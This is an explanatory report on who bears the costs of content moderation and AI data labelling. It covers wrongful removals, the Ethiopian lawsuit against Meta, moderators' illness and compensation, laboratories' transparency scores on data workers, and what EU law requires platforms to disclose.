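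Users lose time, income and reputation when machines make mistakes. In 2025 the BBC reported on people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Some lost photographs or business accounts, and several got them back only after journalists contacted Meta. A wrongful removal for spam is a nuisance, but a false accusation of child abuse can do serious harm even if the platform later reverses it.

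Appealing is also unpaid work. TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos after appeals in the second quarter of 2026. If each successful appeal took five minutes, users spent 525,000 hours correcting TikTok's mistakes, equal to a year's work for about 290 full-time staff. This excludes time spent by people who gave up or whose appeals were wrongly rejected.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. But the body can't force the platform to restore a post. A shop owner who loses a month's sales would have to claim compensation separately and show that the platform broke the law, which few people will do over a few hundred euros.

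Harmful content that moderation misses can do far more damage, as in the case of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the Tigray war, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel group. Commenters called him a "snake" and urged people to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

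His son Abrham is suing Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, another Ethiopian, and a Kenyan rights group. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, according to Gathimba. It illustrates how long a family may wait for a decision and how hard it is to prove what caused the harm. The court may have to ask whether the killers saw the posts, whether faster removal would have saved Abrham's father, and whether Meta is responsible for what its algorithm recommended. The events happened before language models took over much of Meta's moderation, so the case can't show that AI made things worse.

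### Volunteers

Unpaid volunteers do some of the moderation that platforms miss or choose not to pay for. Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated in 2022 that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day. At $20 an hour, that is $3.4 million a year. The estimate is a minimum because it is based on recorded actions and leaves out some of the reading and discussion behind them.

AI adds to this work because it can invent a plausible article in seconds, but somebody has to look up the references to find out that they don't exist. In 2025, Wikipedia's volunteers agreed on a faster way to delete articles that were plainly AI-generated and unchecked.

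Some platforms now rely on volunteers by design. Under community notes, users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. X told the parliamentary committee that it had 1.25 million contributors, and Meta said that about 180,000 people in its American trial had written about two million notes. Meta still pays professional fact-checkers in Britain but hopes to extend the notes worldwide. Contributors choose their own topics and can stop at any time, so their risk of harm is much lower than a moderator's. But if they spend their evenings on war footage, they have no employer to provide counselling. X lets AI draft notes, but people still have to rate them.

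### Whether losing a harmful job is a gain

The strongest argument for automation is that the job can do more harm than its wages make up for. PTSD may last for years after the contract ends, reduce later earnings and damage family life. Workers who accept the job often don't know what they will see. Automation also protects people who have not been hired yet. If moderators stay for two years on average, a post that lasts ten years exposes five people, so closing it now puts one person out of work and spares the next four any exposure.

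This is a good reason not to keep people watching killings merely to preserve employment, but it is much less comforting to the person who is dismissed. Someone who already has PTSD will still have it after AI takes over the queue, and may lose the income and insurance that paid for treatment. In the Nairobi trial, a referral to Sama raised earnings by 37%, so dismissed workers may end up with considerably worse pay. Where an agency takes over the work, other people still have to view the material, and only the worker who lost the job is spared it.

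Economists distinguish between a change whose winners could compensate the losers and one whose winners actually do. Automation can easily meet the first condition. Suppose AI permanently replaces a London moderator on £25,000 a year, and the company pays six months' wages (£12,500) and a year of weekly therapy at £70 a session (£3,640). The total, £16,140, is less than eight months of the saved salary, ignoring what the AI costs to run. The same package for all 439 jobs would cost about £7.1 million, roughly half of one per cent of the $2 billion that TikTok (2026) says it spent on trust and safety in 2025.

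A treatment fund could pay only for reviewers who ask for treatment, so it would cost less if, as companies could object, many reviewers are healthy and don't need a year of therapy. Employers commonly have to pay for injuries that their work causes, though companies could also object that employers in other industries don't pay for former staff's health care. For reviewers, the difficulty is proving that the work caused the injury. A fund that required a diagnosis and a record of exposure would avoid most of that dispute. It would work only if the platform paid into it directly, since an outsourcing firm may close before the symptoms end.

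For now, compensation depends mainly on where someone worked and who signed the contract:

| Cost | Who bears most of it | Compensation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illness among Facebook's US moderators | Moderators, with a contribution from Facebook | $52 million settlement in four states, at least $1,000 each |
| Illness among Facebook's moderators in Kenya | Moderators and their families | No final ruling against Meta or Sama |
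| A moderator's illness in Barcelona | Social insurance and the moderator | Work-injury benefits, with no payment by Meta ordered |
| Illness among US annotators | Annotators | Injury claim against Scale AI; the Surge AI suit mainly concerns wages |
| Jobs lost at TikTok in London | Dismissed staff | Settlements for some, tribunal claims by others |
| Jobs lost at Sama in Nairobi | Dismissed staff | Legal minimum of 15 days' pay per year of service |
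| Wrongful removals | Users | Usually only the return of the post or account |
| Harm that moderation misses | Victims and their families | The Ethiopian case is still in court |
| Unpaid moderation | Volunteers | Usually none |

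## What laboratories and platforms disclose about this labour

A worker who seeks compensation from a platform or an AI laboratory may have to show which firm supplied the work, what it paid and what rules the client set. Outsiders need the same facts to judge whether automation is making the work safer. Large platforms in the European Union must publish some figures about their human reviewers. AI laboratories have no similar duty, and most publish very little.

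### How the Transparency Index scores data labour

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of openness. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. A developer gets one point for each indicator it satisfies and nothing for a partial answer. Twelve indicators cover how it acquired its training data, and three of those concern the people who produce data:

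| Indicator | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| New human-generated data sources | The five largest sources of new data made by people, such as a named annotation company |
| Instructions for data generation | The instructions those people received |
| Data laborer practices | Pay, each country with at least a quarter of the workers, and labour protections |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored zero on all three labour indicators, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs the index. Elon Musk's xAI also scored zero on them, because it got none of the 12 points for data acquisition. IBM got all 12, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs got 11, so AI21 must have satisfied at least two of the labour indicators. Meta got four points and the Chinese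 laboratory DeepSeek two, but these totals don't show how either company did on labour. Microsoft declined to take part.

The index measures disclosure, not working conditions. Stanford CRFM's invented example of a good answer on labour practices includes a supplier in Kenya that pays 15,000 shillings a month, about half of Sama's lowest salary in 2025. A developer can also get the point by stating that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated. Anthropic didn't get the point because the scorers found nothing about pay, although they did find significant information about its wellbeing standards.

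These scores apply to models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and do not reflect anything the companies have published since. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already found a lack of disclosure about labour across the industry. Companies have also become less willing to submit reports. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to do so, compared with 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

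### Seven companies compared

Journalists and campaigners have filled some of the gaps. Rojas obtained statements from several laboratories for *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an article for the news agency AFP. Silva mapped the laboratories' suppliers. The summary below draws on their work, the index, and company documents from 2025 and 2026. A dash means these sources contain no information on that point, which is not evidence that a company has no rules or treats workers badly.

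| Company | Suppliers | Number and location of workers | Pay floor | Rules on harmful content | Health support after contract | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scale AI, according to AFP | – | "Fair" pay, no figure | General rules on workplace safety | – | – |
| Anthropic | Surge AI, according to AFP | – | $16 an hour | Wellbeing standards for suppliers | – | – |
| Google | Refused to name them | – | Above the local living wage, as a guideline | – | – | – |
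| Meta | Refused to name them | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Appen, Clickworker and others, through its own labelling platform | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Outsiders can identify some of a company's suppliers even when it refuses to name them. Silva linked 15 suppliers to Google and 15 to Microsoft. In a human rights assessment of its AI supply chain, Microsoft identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers. That is more candid than a general promise of fair treatment, but it doesn't show how many workers have been harmed.

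In its March 2026 account of the move to AI moderation, Meta promised to share successes and challenges and said it plans to strengthen its own team of specialists. But the account gives no figures for reviewers before or after the change and doesn't describe the support they get. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) mentions that people help monitor its AI models and products for misuse after launch, work that can also involve reading harmful material.

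Injury figures would be hard to interpret even if companies published them. Self-employed annotators don't normally appear in a company's injury records, and symptoms may start or continue after the work ends. A figure of zero would mean little unless freelancers and former workers could report illness.

### Anthropic's $16 an hour and OpenAI's supplier rules

Anthropic told Rojas that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers and that its subcontractors must follow wellbeing rules for workers who deal with sensitive content.

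If the pay floor of $16 an hour applies worldwide, it is very high for some countries. A 160-hour month would bring in $2,560, more than ten times Sama's lowest salary in 2025. In the United States the floor is modest, one dollar above the median in the union's survey and slightly below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50. Anthropic's statement to AFP does not specify whether the floor varies by country or covers time waiting for tasks. It also matters whether the $16 is what the worker receives or what the supplier charges, since OpenAI paid Sama several times what the labellers took home.

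A contract supports the statement about wellbeing. Anthropic's Inbound Services Agreement, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, requires suppliers of crowd work to meet the "minimum expectations" in a separate set of wellbeing standards and to "consider implementing" the best practices, so only the minimum expectations are binding. In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic listed data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data and referred readers to this agreement for the standards. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, refers only to "our procurement contracts", which doesn't identify a document that outsiders could look up.

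The evidence for Anthropic's $16 pay floor is weaker. Stanford CRFM found no information about pay when it scored Anthropic in 2025. Workers also can't tell whether the floor applies unless they know a task is for Anthropic, and the secrecy of annotation work can keep them from knowing.

OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for subcontractors on workplace safety, fair compensation, non-discrimination and workers' rights, and that it acts on breaches of contract. It gave no pay figure, so "fair" could mean anything from the legal minimum to a comfortable wage. Its entries for all three labour indicators in the index read "Not disclosed". OpenAI had also expected Sama to look after its labellers in Kenya, but there was still a dispute over whether they could get counselling.

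Neither company told AFP who checks that suppliers comply. Work can pass from a laboratory to an annotation company, then to a subsidiary or local firm, and finally to a freelancer. The laboratory's contract binds its direct supplier, but the freelancer isn't a party to it and normally can't enforce it. A laboratory that relies on complaints will probably hear few, because workers may have signed non-disclosure agreements and may fear losing tasks.

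Google says it imposes a code of conduct on subcontractors and audits them regularly. In September 2025, GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helped train Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay differences and asked for better conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' employment conditions. Rojas reports no audit results, so it is unclear whether an audit had picked up the complaints or whether Google would have acted on them. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it dismissed people for complaining.

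Only a few suppliers have been independently assessed. Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 intermediaries in Silva's sample, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected freedom of association and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen told Silva that it had since set pay rates at or above the local minimum wage and begun offering on-demand wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale AI called Fairwork's method too subjective. A laboratory could help settle such disputes by giving outside assessors access to its suppliers' payslips and workers.

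### The Partnership on AI's guidance

Google's guideline on living wages comes from its work with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups. The partnership publishes guidance on "data enrichment", a term that includes annotation and human feedback. In the index, Google describes five steps for its staff, which it developed with the partnership:

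- choose a suitable way of paying, and pay all workers above the local living wage
- run a pilot before starting the full project
- find workers suited to the task
- give them tested instructions or training materials
- set up regular communication with them

Google tried its new policies on a few data projects before extending them to the wider organisation. Piloting a task is especially useful when workers are paid by the task, because it shows how long the work takes. It could also show how much harmful material the work involves and how people react to it. None of the five steps, as Google summarises them, limits exposure or provides treatment. Stanford CRFM gave Google no point for them because they describe a general policy rather than the conditions of the people who worked on Gemini.

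Silva also notes that Google has adopted guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work. The index's entries on labour at OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention the partnership's guidance, though both companies may follow similar rules. Adoption is voluntary and doesn't guarantee that suppliers will pass the money on to workers. None of the four suppliers that Fairwork assessed guaranteed a living wage, so a client that wants its workers to earn one would need to put the rate in the contract and check what they are paid.

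### What task designers tell workers

Whatever a company's policy, the person who designs a task often decides what annotators learn before starting it. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 of these task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, all but one in the United States. Nineteen had used the crowdwork platform Prolific, 17 had used Mechanical Turk, and 17 had designed tasks involving hate speech. The researchers found them through LinkedIn, publications and referrals. Designers who never think about risk may have been less likely to volunteer. The findings also apply better to small tasks on open platforms than to large outsourced projects.

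The designers largely guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that regular internet use had hardened workers. Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a limit, and a third considered what proportion of it was negative.

Task designers also disagreed about what counts as a warning. One thought an accurate description of the task was enough. Others wrote that there might be sensitive material without saying what kind, while a few specified hate speech or warned of reactions such as fear and depression. One designer assured workers that they could leave at any time without harm, but anyone who left early lost the pay.

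Some designers kept warnings vague or left them out because they feared influencing the results. A warning may lead workers to find more prejudice because they expect it, or put off the people whose reactions the designer wants. One designer did not use Prolific's filter for workers who had agreed to see sensitive content, because the project needed people who were sensitive to it. Speed was also a concern, because warnings and screening can shrink the pool of workers and delay a project.

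Designers were unlikely to be penalised for omitting a warning. One designer in industry said that their company had guidelines but wouldn't punish anyone for ignoring them. Qian and colleagues report that few of the others mentioned any formal way of enforcing such guidelines, and only one described a department that reviewed every task before launch. All the academics said that their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

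The concern that a warning will influence answers is reasonable in an experiment on spontaneous reactions, but much less convincing for most labelling of harmful content, where annotators apply a written rule and the instructions already tell them what to look for. Leaving out the warning can also damage the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. A developer could test whether a warning affects answers by showing it to a random half of the annotators and comparing both groups' answers with gold labels.

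Designers don't always learn about the harm their tasks cause. One stopped asking for comments because workers might exaggerate their complaints. Another was surprised when a worker reported getting PTSD from a task. On one platform, only people who finished a task could fill in the feedback form, so the designer heard nothing from those who left because of the material.

### What European law requires

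The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to report how they use automation in moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate, and to describe the training and assistance they give moderators. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and those moderators' qualifications, training and support. They must also give the accuracy of their automated systems for each language.

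TikTok publishes its European staff numbers and error rates because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it. But the law doesn't require platforms to publish wages, the names of outsourcing firms, hours spent on severe material or cases of illness. A platform can describe its counselling programme without disclosing how many moderators use it. The staff figures also cover only moderation for the EU, so they can leave out a moderator in Nairobi who reviews African posts.

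AI laboratories don't have to publish how many people label their training data, even when the same company runs a platform. The social network X and xAI belong to the same company, which has to report how many people moderate European posts on X but not how many label data for its chatbot, Grok. Meta has to report its moderators for Facebook but not annotators like those at Covalen in Dublin, although both groups may spend their days reading about suicide.

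The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to make the data more transparent, but it won't necessarily reveal much about labour. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, for instance, lists preference data but not the number of people who produced it. Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament, told Rojas that neither the AI rules nor the EU's directive on platform work mentions click workers. Even the existing duty may be easy to evade, a problem Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) discuss in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

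Chaibi sees more promise in an EU directive that requires large companies to check for human rights abuses in their supply chains. Silva expects it to cover the big technology companies, although the EU has weakened it. The directive could make a client look into its suppliers' conditions, but no EU law appears to require an AI laboratory to publish each year how many people label harmful content, where they work and what they earn.

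### Companies' reasons for silence

OpenAI gave the index no reason for withholding information about labour. Anthropic called the details of its human-generated data proprietary. Google argued that detailed information about training data would help attackers reconstruct or manipulate it.

Both reasons are plausible for suppliers' names and labelling instructions. Someone who knew which firm labelled a model's safety data could try to get a job there and submit false labels. Suppliers also learn about their clients' plans. According to Silva, Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it in 2025, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data.

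These reasons don't justify silence about the lowest hourly wage, the daily limit on severe material or the treatment available to former workers. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that an annotator can see a therapist for a year after leaving. Anthropic told AFP its pay floor, and IBM satisfied every indicator on data acquisition. IBM may risk less by disclosing this, because it sells mainly to businesses that want such assurances and isn't competing as directly to build the most capable model. Staff numbers could reveal how much a laboratory is investing in a new model, but the laboratory could publish them as ranges or a year late.

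Contracts with suppliers may also forbid disclosure. Wan and colleagues generally gave credit to companies that clearly explained such a restriction, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't cite one for their data workers. A large client could usually negotiate permission to publish pay and safety terms, especially if it provides much of the supplier's revenue.

Fear of lawsuits may matter more than any of the stated reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why companies publish less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. The same fear could affect labour disclosures, because a client that sets wages, limits hours and inspects working conditions looks more like an employer, and Meta denies being one in Kenya. A cautious lawyer might advise a laboratory to publish general principles and leave the details to its suppliers. Lawmakers could remove much of this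 incentive by requiring all laboratories to publish the same basic facts, and by specifying that checking on workers' safety does not by itself make a client their employer.
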